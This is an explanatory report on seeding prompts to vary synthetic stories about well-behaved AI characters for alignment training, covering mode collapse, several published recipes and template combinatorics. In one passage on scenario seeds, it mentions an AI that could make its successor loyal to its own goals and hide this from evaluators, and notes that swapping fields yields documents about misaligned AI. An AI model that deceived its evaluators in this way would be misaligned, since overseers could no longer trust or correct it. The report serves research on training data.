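# Persona and attribute seeding for varied synthetic stories about AI characters

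## Why does a model asked for many stories about a good AI keep writing similar ones?

Persona and attribute seeding is a way to get a language model to write many different texts from essentially one request. Developers who need ten thousand stories change a detail in each copy of the prompt, such as a word the story must contain, its narrator, or its setting. Most research on the technique concerns ordinary fiction and general training text. Some developers and researchers also use it to produce stories in which an AI character behaves well, then train models on those stories.

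Developers ask for many such stories because a model may learn from its training text how AI systems are supposed to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on text with varying amounts of material about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about aligned AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Developers who hope to use this effect presumably want the stories to differ so that the model learns a way of acting rather than memorising one story.

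Without further instruction, a model's stories differ very little. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five plain requests such as "Write a story" to four models, 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and 51.2% contained a lighthouse. None of the requests mentioned an AI character, so the figures apply to stories about good AIs only by analogy, but the causes researchers propose do not depend on a story's subject.

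### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The process then repeats with the new token added to the text. Two runs of the same prompt produce different text because the random draws differ.

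Temperature, written T, controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. The software divides each score z by T before it computes the probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the probabilities to 75% and 25%, while lowering it to 0.5 changes them to roughly 99% and 1%. A higher temperature should therefore produce more varied stories.

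Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's stories slightly more varied. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, reported that stories for small children stayed very repetitive even at a high temperature, and later tests agree. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, measured how far apart in meaning Llama-3.1-8B's stories for the same prompt were, on a scale where 0 means identical. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 increased the average distance from 0.116 to 0.138. They also retrained a copy of the model for diversity, which reached 0.215 at the lowest temperature. Raising the retrained copy's temperature slightly widened the range of names, style and tone but hardly changed the range of genres.

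Newer models show similar results. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, showed a judge a reference story and two candidates and asked which candidate had the more similar narrative. They tested the effect of temperature on three versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. For the earliest version, the judge chose a second story by the same model 99.2% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 76.9% at 1.0. Temperature made little difference for the two versions trained on preferences. The test stopped at 1.0, but there is little room to go higher. *LLM Discussion* (2024), which used a task about unusual uses for objects, reports that higher temperatures varied the wording more but did not increase creativity, and produced nonsense from 1.6 upwards.

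Repeated sampling changes a story's wording more than its plot, partly because the model samples tokens, and almost any change of tokens can leave the event the same. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman the way, and sampled 100 continuations at temperature 1. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells the man to give up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled it. Their sentences varied a good deal, but the policeman was consistently helpful. He said to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and a bakery served as a landmark in 16.

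The other reason is that the model has few alternatives to draw from. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, which they call the branching factor. In the Llama models they studied, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of a text, for instance from 12 to 1.2. The number usually fell further as the text went on. Raising the temperature does little to change such a concentrated distribution. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a 99% probability at T = 1, it still has about 98% at T = 1.2. If a story's premise takes shape in its first sentences, which seems likely for short stories, then the model chooses it at the point where this training has reduced its options the most.

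### Mode collapse and its proposed causes

Researchers call this narrowing *mode collapse*, a model's tendency to return a few typical outputs although many others would fit the prompt. In most explanations, the cause is post-training. Developers first train a "base" model to predict a large body of text. In post-training, they fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then adjust it towards answers that people prefer (preference training).

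*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scored the diversity of poems written by one family of 70-billion-parameter models at each of these stages. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference training.

They attribute the collapse to human raters' preference for familiar text. To test this, they used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias.

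A modest bias of this kind can have a large effect. Under the standard formula for preference training, the probability of a response y becomes proportional to

p_base(y)^γ × exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where r is the true quality of the response and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. When many responses are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and only the exponent γ matters. If γ were 3, a plot that was twice as likely as another before training would be eight times as likely after it. Fiction is the sort of task where this bites, because a request for a story has countless acceptable answers and quality seldom decides between them.

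Raters' preferences are a good explanation for part of the problem, but they cannot explain the larger of the two drops, from 45.4% to 20.8%, which came before preference training. Zhang and colleagues accept that supervised fine-tuning narrows output for separate reasons. The raters were also judging helpfulness in general, not storytelling.

A preference for familiar text also does not obviously explain why the stories feature lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's public training data. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, against 2.7 in contemporary novels, 4.0 in the fiction used for pretraining and 52.7 in the stories used for post-training. Only 3,053 of 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words, although the share grew from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning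 that followed. Their untested guess is that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the rest of that data, and leaves quiet lighthouse keepers as the safe choice. The two explanations may be compatible, since a name that is rare in text overall could still be the most likely one after the words "Write a story". But a preference for familiar text better explains why the stories become similar than why they share these particular names and settings.

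Models also don't always collapse into similar outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, some fine-tuned models produce output that is more varied than the text it should match.

### Different models, similar answers

Using several *generators* (the language models that write the stories) is a less promising remedy than it first appears, because evidence suggests that different models produce similar output.

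In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. They compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar content. The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 is the maximum. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, while a smaller group of responses described it as a weaver.

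Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these numbers prove less than they seem to. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues' range for different models begins at about that level, so a good part of the similarity may reflect only a shared topic and format. The rest is real, since response pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. In the part of the original data that Schaeffer and colleagues could re-examine, the river appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving, the second group, in only 3.3%. One dominant answer with a long tail of rare ones is still not much variety. They also point out that nobody had checked how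 often people choose the river.

For stories, D K and Hatzel did compare models with people. They used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, stories that people had posted there, and stories from ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. When the reference story came from a model, a human-written candidate was the closer match only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time. For most of the larger models, a second story from the same model was the closer match in 80% to 90% of its comparisons. For people, a second human story was the closer match in 30.8%, so a human story usually resembled some model's story more than another person's. This is much stronger evidence of convergence than the metaphor study provides, and it concerns plots. Alternating between generators should add some variety, but not as much as a group of human authors would.

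### What a seeded prompt looks like

Projects therefore change the prompt itself. An unseeded prompt for the kind of story at issue might read:

> Write a short story about an AI that stays honest when a lie would be easier.

A seeded version might read:

> Write *a diary entry* set in *a village pharmacy*, narrated by *a night-shift pharmacist who distrusts computers*. In it, an AI that *checks prescriptions* stays honest when a lie would be easier. Use the word *umbrella*.

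The words in roman type are the *template*, the fixed text with empty slots. Each slot stands for an *attribute*, a named property of the story such as its form, setting or the AI's job. Each attribute has a *pool*, a list of possible values, and a short program draws one value from each pool for every new prompt. A *seed* is any varying ingredient added to the prompt this way, including the required word. The pharmacist is a *persona*, a short description of a person that can define the author, the narrator or a character.

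The program's draws change everything in the template except the statement that the AI "stays honest when a lie would be easier". The generator fills in what that means in each story.

### Four levels of difference

Two stories can differ in wording, in surface details such as names, places and jobs, in plot, and at the *decision point*, the moment when the AI character chooses between acting with integrity and an attractive alternative. *Integrity* here means staying honest and keeping to stated principles when doing otherwise would be advantageous or go unnoticed.

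Stories can easily share a plot while differing in their details. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished and her partner finds her side of the bed cold. One has a mug on the drying rack, another a note on the fridge, and the third a half-read book. *CriticaLLM* (2026), on language models as game masters, found the same pattern in 200 opening plots per model, where the plots stayed similar while the villains varied more.

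A project can fix repetition at one level, such as character names, and leave the other levels unchanged. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories with blanks for the names, then filled the blanks with names that had not come up often before. The chance that two randomly drawn characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, but the plots stayed the same because the stories were complete before the names were added.

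None of these studies looked at a decision point. The pharmacy diary and a folk tale about an AI that steers a ferry would share a decision point, though nothing else, if each AI discovered its own mistake, saw that nobody would ever notice, and owned up at once. The decision point would be different if a manager ordered the AI to backdate a record, or if a frightened patient begged it for a comforting lie.

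### What the usual measures register

Studies of variety mostly rely on four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Levels it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated word sequences | How often the same short runs of words recur across the stories | Wording; surface details where names or phrases recur |
| Compression ratio | The size of the collection divided by its size after file compression, which is higher for repetitive text | Wording; surface details where names or phrases recur |
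| Embedding similarity | The average similarity between the embeddings of pairs of stories | Surface details and plot, blended with topic and style |
| Number of clusters | How many groups an algorithm finds among the embeddings | The same blend |

Xu and colleagues tested how well such measures track plot. Four people judged whether pairs of passages shared a plot element, and the researchers correlated their judgements with each measure. The correlation was 0.07 for compression ratio, 0.23 for a measure of repeated word sequences, 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.85 for GPT-4's answers to the same question. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 20 pairs, but the gap between compression ratio and GPT-4 is wide.

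Schaeffer and colleagues got 42 clusters with one algorithm, 5 with another and 4 with a third on the same set of 2,150 metaphors, so a cluster count is meaningful only when compared with another count from the same method.

No measure in the table assesses the AI's decision separately from the rest of the story. Changing the setting and narrator can lower the embedding similarity of two stories even when the AI faces the same temptation in both and resists it in the same way. To detect this repetition, a person or a model has to read each story and label the AI's choice.

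## How have projects seeded their stories about AI characters?

Several groups have published methods for generating large collections of text about well-behaved AI characters. The main ones are Hyperstition AI, a small fiction project; Geodesic Research, which led the work of Tice and colleagues; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The methods differ mainly in where the seeds come from. Some use old books, lists of settings and genres, or writing about AI risk. In others, the generator creates its own seeds, planning thousands of documents before writing any.

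### Borrowed plots

Aaron Silverbook started Hyperstition to change the writing about AI that future models are trained on. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, his request for funding, he guessed that training data contains about 700 million words of fiction in which an AI misbehaves and 300 million in which it behaves well. He estimated that $7,000 would double the amount of fiction about well-behaved AI, because a model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars.

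The novels retell existing plots with an AI added. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who stays loyal to the end. The prompts contained many pages of writing advice, and the models had to plan the plot step by step and imitate particular authors. The team also switched between models in the middle of a book and ran editing passes for consistency. Even so, Silverbook still thought the results rather poor after the first 500 novels. The models dropped plot threads, confused characters' names and repeated stock phrases, sometimes a dozen times in one novel.

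The full collection of 5,000 novels appeared in November 2025. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook says he didn't let the models invent the plots because, in his experience, models are bad at judging when a story should end. They lose track of which plot threads are open and how tense the story should be at each point, so a long story drifts towards a bland average. A ready-made outline supplies the structure that the model fails to maintain.

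The recipe has three steps:

1. Find a plot outline. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten sent in about 200, but most had too little detail about the beginning, middle and end. For about 2,000 novels, Silverbook asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise popular public-domain works beat by beat. This worked, but the process was fragile and the models often got confused. He took the next 3,000 outlines from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries from Wikipedia.
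2. Add three random entries from TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues recurring plot devices and character types. The model works them into the outline.
3. Have the model write the novel from the altered outline, with the AI character included.

Silverbook borrowed plots for structure, but this should also help with variety, because the premise comes from the outline rather than the model. A borrowed plot also brings a setting, a cast and a conflict that already fit together.

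The drawback is that most of the original plots have no AI in them, so the hard choices belong to other characters. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck must decide whether to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Unless the generator gives the AI such a choice, the AI is only a decent bystander. The AI seems to end up in that role fairly often. Tice and colleagues trained models on 5,219 texts from this collection, averaging about 169,000 tokens each, and on Hyperstition's later short stories. They note that in both sets the well-behaved character is often not the main character.

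The random tropes may have the same weakness, since a trope can change the plot without changing what the AI does. Silverbook added them for novelty and does not compare novels with and without them.

### Attributes drawn from lists

Hyperstition's second collection came from a proposal by the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Alex Cloud. They suggested inventing a kind of being that no existing story describes, writing many stories in which it is always good, and telling a model trained on them that it is one of these beings. The model would then have no bad examples of its own kind to imitate. Silverbook first planned to represent the being with a small diamond symbol. A reader warned him that an online subculture already used it, so the team chose "XXF" instead, which other researchers can replace with any name.

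The collection contains 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, according to *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook's second progress report. None is openly about an AI. In the template, the team forbade any mention of AI, robots, computers or algorithms, and told the generator never to explain what the beings are or where they come from. The beings represent an AI only when a developer tells a model that it is one of them.

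The fixed part of the template sets out how the beings behave. They are helpful companions and always appear in relationships with people. The generator has to show their values through action, for example by putting a being in a difficult situation where it chooses honesty and showing the results. Every story must clearly show how the being's choice leads to an outcome that is good for people. The beings may struggle, make minor mistakes and suffer real losses for doing the right thing, but their commitment to good values never changes.

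The template has ten slots. Three hold principles that the being must demonstrate. The others hold the challenge it faces, the scale of the stakes, the era, the form, the being's role, the tone and the target length. The pools for four of these attributes look like this:

| Attribute | Size of pool | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Principles (three per story) | 58 | Protecting private information; not seeking power over others; not giving medical advice |
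| Era | About 300 | Song Dynasty China; civil-rights-era Alabama; Lagos in the 2040s |
| Form | 16 | Folk tale; journal entry; letter; narrative poem |
| Role | 41 | Wise advisor; merchant's partner; quiet presence in the background |

One prompt might therefore ask for a journal entry from Song Dynasty China in which a merchant's partner keeps a customer's secret. Silverbook also reports that every prompt ended with random words and an entry from TV Tropes. The published template has no slot for either, so the team presumably appended them after filling it in.

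Drawing values separately can produce prompts that contradict themselves. Hyperstition based the principles on the ones Anthropic published for Claude, and many of them make sense only for a chatbot. According to the pool, the beings do not claim to have bodies or feelings and do not build personal relationships, but the roles include a travelling companion and a loyal friend. One principle requires the beings to present themselves accurately as artificial, which is hard to do in a story that may not explain what they are. A being that is only "mentioned in passing", another of the roles, can hardly demonstrate three principles through a difficult choice. With independent draws, the generator will regularly have to ignore part of its prompt, which may well be the principle.

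The Silverbook team also struggled to get models to write stories about the principles of opposing racism and preventing human extinction, because the obvious villains would be a very racist character and somebody trying to end the world. They could work around this only some of the time. A model that avoids such villains will also avoid some of the situations where good behaviour is hardest. The team judged the project's stories far too repetitive for people to enjoy.

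### Scenarios crossed with surface forms

Tice and colleagues began with the AI's decision and varied the kind of document around it. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 blog posts, podcast transcripts and other writing about AI safety, and had it turn the ideas into short scenarios. Each scenario came with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned but tempting. They report that working from these texts made the scenarios more diverse. They used the scenarios to test the trained models, and also used 2,671 of them as seeds for documents.

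For each document, the researchers filled four fields in the prompt. The example below summarises one of the scenarios they print.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | An AI is designing its successor and can decide whose goals the successor will have |
| Action taken | It gives the successor the developers' goals, even though its own preferences may be lost |
| Action not taken | It makes the successor loyal to its own goals and hides this from evaluators |
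| Topics | Successor alignment, deception, value preservation |

The accompanying instructions specified a *surface form*, the kind of document the text should be written as: a research paper, news article, lecture transcript, textbook chapter, science fiction passage or film summary. The generator had to explain what the AI did, why, and why it would not take the other action, and it had to paraphrase the two actions instead of copying them. The researchers could produce a document about a misaligned AI just by swapping the two action fields.

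This gives every document a decision point and a reason for the choice. But most of the documents are hardly stories. Four of the six forms are non-fiction, and even in the fiction, much of the text is explanation. One film summary, about an AI called Lumen that designs its own successors, includes long lists of Lumen's methods and motives.

The seeds are also few for the number of documents. Crossing 2,671 scenarios with six forms gives about 16,000 combinations, but the researchers generated an average of 2,815 aligned documents per scenario. If they used the forms equally, about 470 documents shared both a scenario and a form. These could differ only through random sampling and the choice of generator, and neither adds much variety. The paper's main text lists six generators, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but the caption beside the prompt names only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite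 and GPT-5 Nano.

Other projects have reused the documents or the method. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used 230,000 of the aligned documents instead of writing new ones. Geodesic's later project, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), crosses 500 behaviours per topic with a pool of 100 document types, although most of its documents describe an AI misbehaving in a special training mode.

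### One prompt with a changing title

Anthropic's earliest published recipe uses almost no seeds. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated stories for synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text. They used a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so the prompt imitates a document in which a story comes next.

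The prompt opens with Claude's full constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. A short passage then states that Anthropic asked Claude for fictional stories about superintelligent AI, that the story below is one of them, and that its AI embodies the constitution. The prompt ends with a title, and the model continues with the story. Only the title and the stated length vary between prompts.

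Using a base model may make up for some of the missing seeds, since the base model in Zhang and colleagues' test wrote much more varied poems than its post-trained versions. A title also comes just before the opening sentences, where it can influence the premise most. But every prompt contains the same long constitution and mention of superintelligent AI, which probably makes the stories' subjects more similar. The first experiment used 14 million tokens of these stories.

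Kutasov and colleagues later generated about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, in which the AI shows what they call good "mental health". The character sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narrator describes what this is like for the character, for instance through an inner monologue. Many of the stories are about ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The researchers reasoned that a model's idea of a character comes largely from human psychology, so a psychologically healthy AI character might generalise as a healthy person would. They are unsure whether the theme matters, and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well.

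This changes what the stories are about more than how much they vary. A story about an AI that accepts criticism calmly can show in detail how the AI thinks, but 12,000 stories could all show the same thinking.

### Fan-out

Anthropic's main method for getting variety is *fan-out*. The model lists categories, divides each one into subcategories, and then writes documents within each subcategory. Kutasov and colleagues illustrate it with a collection that imitates text from the internet:

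1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. Claude divides each type into subtypes. One example is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. This produces several thousand subtypes.
3. Claude drafts documents for each subtype, with the constitution in the prompt. It can write several in one session, where it sees the earlier ones and is more likely to make the next one different.
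4. A new instance of Claude, which has not seen the drafting, lists each draft's problems and rewrites it to fit the constitution better.
5. Claude scores the documents for consistency with the constitution, and the researchers use the scores to filter them.

The researchers put the same introductory text in the prompt at every layer. They use it to ask for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, and to discourage specific dates and authors' names. They give fictional stories about well-behaved AIs as an example of a useful document. They also ban a few common names in the drafting prompt.

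Fan-out avoids the contradictions that separate draws can cause, because the model invents each subcategory to suit its parent category. Listing also reduces repetition, since a model that has just written "podcast transcript" is unlikely to write it again as the next item. But the list still comes from the model, and a model that keeps writing the same few stories may also keep listing the same few categories.

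The five-layer example also branches only on the kind of document. The first two layers don't specify what the AI character will face or do, so the model generates these details while drafting. The last two steps may even reduce variety, because they bring every document closer to the same constitution and remove those that depart from it.

Newer versions branch on principles and situations. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) adapted a branching method that Anthropic had used for conversations about ethical dilemmas. Claude Opus 5 extracted 40 principles from the constitution, listed 10 types of situation for each, and invented 10 concrete situations per type. This gave 4,000 situations, each meant to put pressure on a principle.

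The researchers then had the model draft 18,000 stories about an AI character with no particular identity. The character shows psychological skills much like those in Anthropic's later stories, and the narrator describes its inner experience. A fresh instance of the model rewrote each draft, and the researchers kept stories that scored at least 8 out of 10 for both quality and consistency with the constitution. This and other filters left 16,321 stories. The description of the method suggests that the stories used the same 4,000 situations as the conversations, which would mean about four stories per situation.

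Lowet and Kurzeja also measured the variety of their stories, so their work is some of the most direct evidence about stories with AI characters. For comparison, they built a second collection from a handbook about careful work that did not discuss ethics. For it, they used 3,000 situations and also assigned each one a subject from a list of 43, such as cooking or astronomy.

| Measure | Stories based on the constitution | Stories based on the handbook |
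|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of vocabulary between two stories (lower is more varied) | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Share of four-word sequences that are distinct | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| Share of stories in the largest of 50 clusters | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Groups of near-identical stories | 0 | 0 |

An even division into 50 clusters would put 2% of the stories in each, so no single kind of story dominates either collection. The handbook stories are slightly more varied on three of the four measures. The list of subjects may have helped, but the two collections are about such different things that comparing them can't show whether it did. All four measures also depend on wording, so they are weak evidence of how varied the AI's decisions are.

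The researchers did find repetition in the conversations they generated with the same model. About a third of the system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, began with the label "Deployment context:". A phrase in the researchers' template had caused this, so they reworded it and removed enough examples to bring the label's share below 1%. The fixed wording of a story template could presumably cause similar repetition.

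*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes another principle-based fan-out. Claude Opus 4.6 divides a description of the desired behaviour into broad areas, then narrower ones, and then individual statements about the model's character. The researchers trained on 25 million tokens of the resulting documents.

Stories generated from different principles can still share a plot. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), researchers generated Reddit threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about Gemini. They found it important to plan three things before writing each document: which trait it would show, what Gemini would do as a result, and how the reader would learn why. For example, Gemini might explain its reasons, or an observer might work them out.

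An early version of the collection nevertheless had a very common plot, which the researchers call the "conversion arc". A character criticises something Gemini did, then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. This plot is a problem only when it recurs across many documents.

To find patterns like this, the researchers had a model read batches of documents and list recurring features. They merged the features that appeared in more than one batch, then had a model count how often each occurred in a larger sample. They also added the conversion arc to a list of things to avoid when drafting and rewriting. They did not test how much each step contributed. The documents were not short stories, but they are a useful warning that texts as visibly different as a Reddit thread and an email can still tell the same story about an AI.

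### The recipes compared

| Recipe | What varies | What stays fixed | Where the seeds come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperstition's novels | Plot outline; three tropes | A helpful AI companion; writing advice | Model summaries of public-domain books; WikiPlots; TV Tropes |
| Hyperstition's XXF stories | Principles, challenge, stakes, era, form, role, tone and length; random words and a trope | Beings that are always good; a choice that leads to a good outcome; no mention of AI | Prepared lists, with principles based on Anthropic's; TV Tropes |
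| Documents by Tice and colleagues | Scenario, pair of actions, topics and surface form | The AI takes the aligned action, and the text explains why | Scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 based on writing about AI safety |
| Base-model stories by Kutasov and colleagues | Title and length | The constitution; a superintelligent AI that embodies it | A title supplied with each prompt |
| Five-layer fan-out by Kutasov and colleagues | Type and subtype of document | The constitution; the introductory text | Claude's own lists |
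| Stories by Lowet and Kurzeja | Principle, type of situation and concrete situation | An AI character with good psychological skills | Lists that Claude Opus 5 derived from the constitution |
| Documents by Google DeepMind | Trait, action and the way the reason appears | Gemini shows the trait | A written list of traits; plans by a model |

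## How many different stories does combining attributes give?

Combining a few lists of attributes usually gives far more prompts than a project will use. The number of possible prompts is the template's *nominal variety*. Its *effective variety* is the number of stories that differ in substance, which is much smaller and harder to count. Most of the evidence about effective variety comes from children's stories, fables and news articles, where AI characters are rare or absent.

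### Counting prompts

If a template draws one value from each of m pools, the number of possible prompts N is the product of the pool sizes:

N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ

Ten settings, ten narrators and ten jobs for the AI give 1,000 prompts. If a template draws several different values from the same pool, and their order doesn't matter, the factor for that pool is "n choose k", the number of ways to pick k values out of n:

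C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

Counting the possible prompts from Hyperstition's XXF template takes both formulas. The template uses three principles from a list of 58, which gives 58 × 57 × 56 / 6 = 30,856 sets. The published lists also contain 304 eras, 41 roles and 16 forms. Multiplying the number of sets by these three numbers gives about 6.2 billion prompts, or roughly 154,000 for each of the 40,000 stories. The template's other slots raise the total.

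### Repeats and overlaps

If every prompt is equally likely, the expected number of identical pairs among n stories is

n(n − 1) / 2N

For the XXF stories this is 0.13, so the chance that any prompt occurs twice is only about one in eight. Adding more lists would bring little improvement.

Partial overlaps are far more common. The table shows how often two randomly chosen XXF stories share a value if the program draws every value with equal probability.

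| Attribute | Possible draws | Chance that two stories share a value | Stories per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 30,856 sets of three | 15.0% (at least one principle) | About 2,070 |
| Form | 16 | 6.3% | 2,500 |
| Role | 41 | 2.4% | About 980 |
| Era | 304 | 0.3% | About 130 |

22.5% of pairs of stories share at least one of the four attributes. Each story therefore shares one or more attributes with about 9,000 others, and two or more with about 590.

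The last column depends only on the size of each pool. Adding a list of 50 kinds of weather would multiply the number of prompts by 50, but there would still be 2,500 stories in each form and about 2,070 about each principle. Getting fewer stories about the same principle requires writing more principles.

### Values that mean the same thing

The XXF pools are also less varied than their sizes suggest. Of the 304 eras, 100 repeat an earlier entry with a different detail in brackets, or with none, so 204 remain if the details are ignored. For example, "Classical Athens" appears on its own, again with the theatre in brackets, and again with debates in the agora. The detail sometimes matters, since the entries that set rural Alabama in Reconstruction and in the civil rights movement are almost a century apart.

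The principles overlap more. Fifteen of the 58 are versions of the same idea, that the beings should be harmless, polite and ethical. For example, in one they aim to be helpful, honest and harmless in all their interactions, and in another they strive to be harmless, helpful and honest in all their interactions. Smaller groups of near-repeats cover non-Western cultures, dangers to living species, putting living beings first, having feelings and having a personal identity. Merging each group into a single principle leaves 35, though another reader might group them differently.

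Even 35 is too generous a count, because the largest group comes up much more often than the others. A fairer figure is the number of equally likely values that would match as often as these do:

effective size = 1 / Σ p(g)²

where p(g) is the probability that a draw comes from group g. For the principles, this is 11.4. For the eras it is 173.

These repeats affect many stories. About 60% of prompts contain at least one of the 15 general principles, and 16% have at least two among their three principles. Both stories have a general principle in 36% of pairs, although only 15% of pairs share a principle with the exact same wording.

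With the duplicates merged, the four lists still allow about 876 million prompts, but that number isn't the main limit on variety, because the stories also depend on how the generator fills in what the prompt leaves open. Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) argue in *Mine, Sample, Render* that every prompt leaves some choices unspecified and that models tend to settle them the same way each time. If the prompt doesn't specify how the AI is tempted or why it resists, thousands of eras and roles may lead to the same choice.

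### Independent and conditional draws

The figures above assume *independent sampling*, in which the program draws each value without regard to the others. The probability of a combination is then

p(era) × p(role) × p(form)

This makes every combination possible, including contradictory ones, and the pool sizes show how common those are. Five of the 41 XXF roles are marginal, so about 4,900 of the 40,000 prompts should combine a barely present character with three principles it has to demonstrate. About 50 should feature a being that works as a healer's aide but must not give medical advice.

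In *conditional sampling*, later draws depend on earlier ones:

p(era) × p(role given era) × p(form given era and role)

The program might draw an era first and then choose among roles that existed at the time. Fan-out works in a similar way.

Projects outside fiction also combine attributes and make some depend on others. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes simulated people with 1,290 attributes, where a person's education depends on their age, and their English depends on their first language and region. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) sets properties of the whole document first, and the medical specialty then limits the possible diagnoses and procedures.

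Another option is to draw attributes independently and then check the combination. *Poplar* (2026) does this for images, testing each combination against common-sense rules and then keeping or repairing it. The rules target contradictions and allow unusual combinations, which seems right for stories too. For example, a folk tale about a hospital's billing software is odd but possible.

NVIDIA's open-source tool for generating datasets lets users set up weighted categories with subcategories, make draws depend on earlier values, and limit one value relative to another. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, recommend building such limits into the draw, because generating freely and discarding failures can distort the mix of attributes. Filtering finished texts can also distort it. In one of their projects, which produced database queries, about 68% of 300,000 candidates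 failed the quality checks. They warn that filters may remove rare and difficult cases, so a project should compare the mix before and after filtering. For stories about integrity, the difficult cases may be the ones most worth keeping.

Triaridis and colleagues go further and learn from real examples which values occur together. They tested this on weather reports for ten cities, with temperature, sky, wind and precipitation as the attributes. GPT-5-mini wrote 3,000 reports by each method, and they counted how many of the weather combinations that occurred in 2017 the reports included.

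| Method | Real combinations covered |
|---|---|
| Ask for a realistic report | 21% |
| Add 300 example reports to the prompt | 24% |
| Draw combinations learned from the examples | 68% |
| Draw combinations from the 2016 weather records | 83% |

Telling the model exactly which weather to describe helped a great deal, but showing it hundreds of varied examples barely helped. The researchers also instructed the model not to replace unusual weather with something more plausible. A story template may need the same instruction, because a generator can silently replace an odd combination and lose the variety that combination was supposed to add.

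This approach is harder to apply to stories about good AIs. A project could use human fiction to work out which jobs suit which eras, but robots in that fiction often turn against people, so the project would have to set the AI's conduct separately.

### Covering every pair

No project can write a story for each of billions of combinations, but it can make sure that every two values meet at least once. Software testers use lists called *covering arrays* for this. Suppose a project has three jobs for the AI, three temptations and three forms. There are 27 combinations, but nine prompts cover every pair:

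| AI's job | Its own unnoticed mistake | An order to falsify a record | A plea for a comforting lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy assistant | Diary | Folk tale | News article |
| Ferry pilot | Folk tale | News article | Diary |
| School tutor | News article | Diary | Folk tale |

Each job meets each temptation once, and each form appears once in every row and column.

The list must be at least as long as the product of the sizes of the two largest pools. For the XXF eras, roles and forms, that minimum is 304 × 41 = 12,464 prompts, which is also enough. Drawing 12,464 prompts at random would miss about 37% of the era-role pairs, while drawing 40,000 would miss only about 4%, so a planned list helps small collections most. It could also pair every principle with every kind of temptation, which matters more for these stories than pairing every era with every role.

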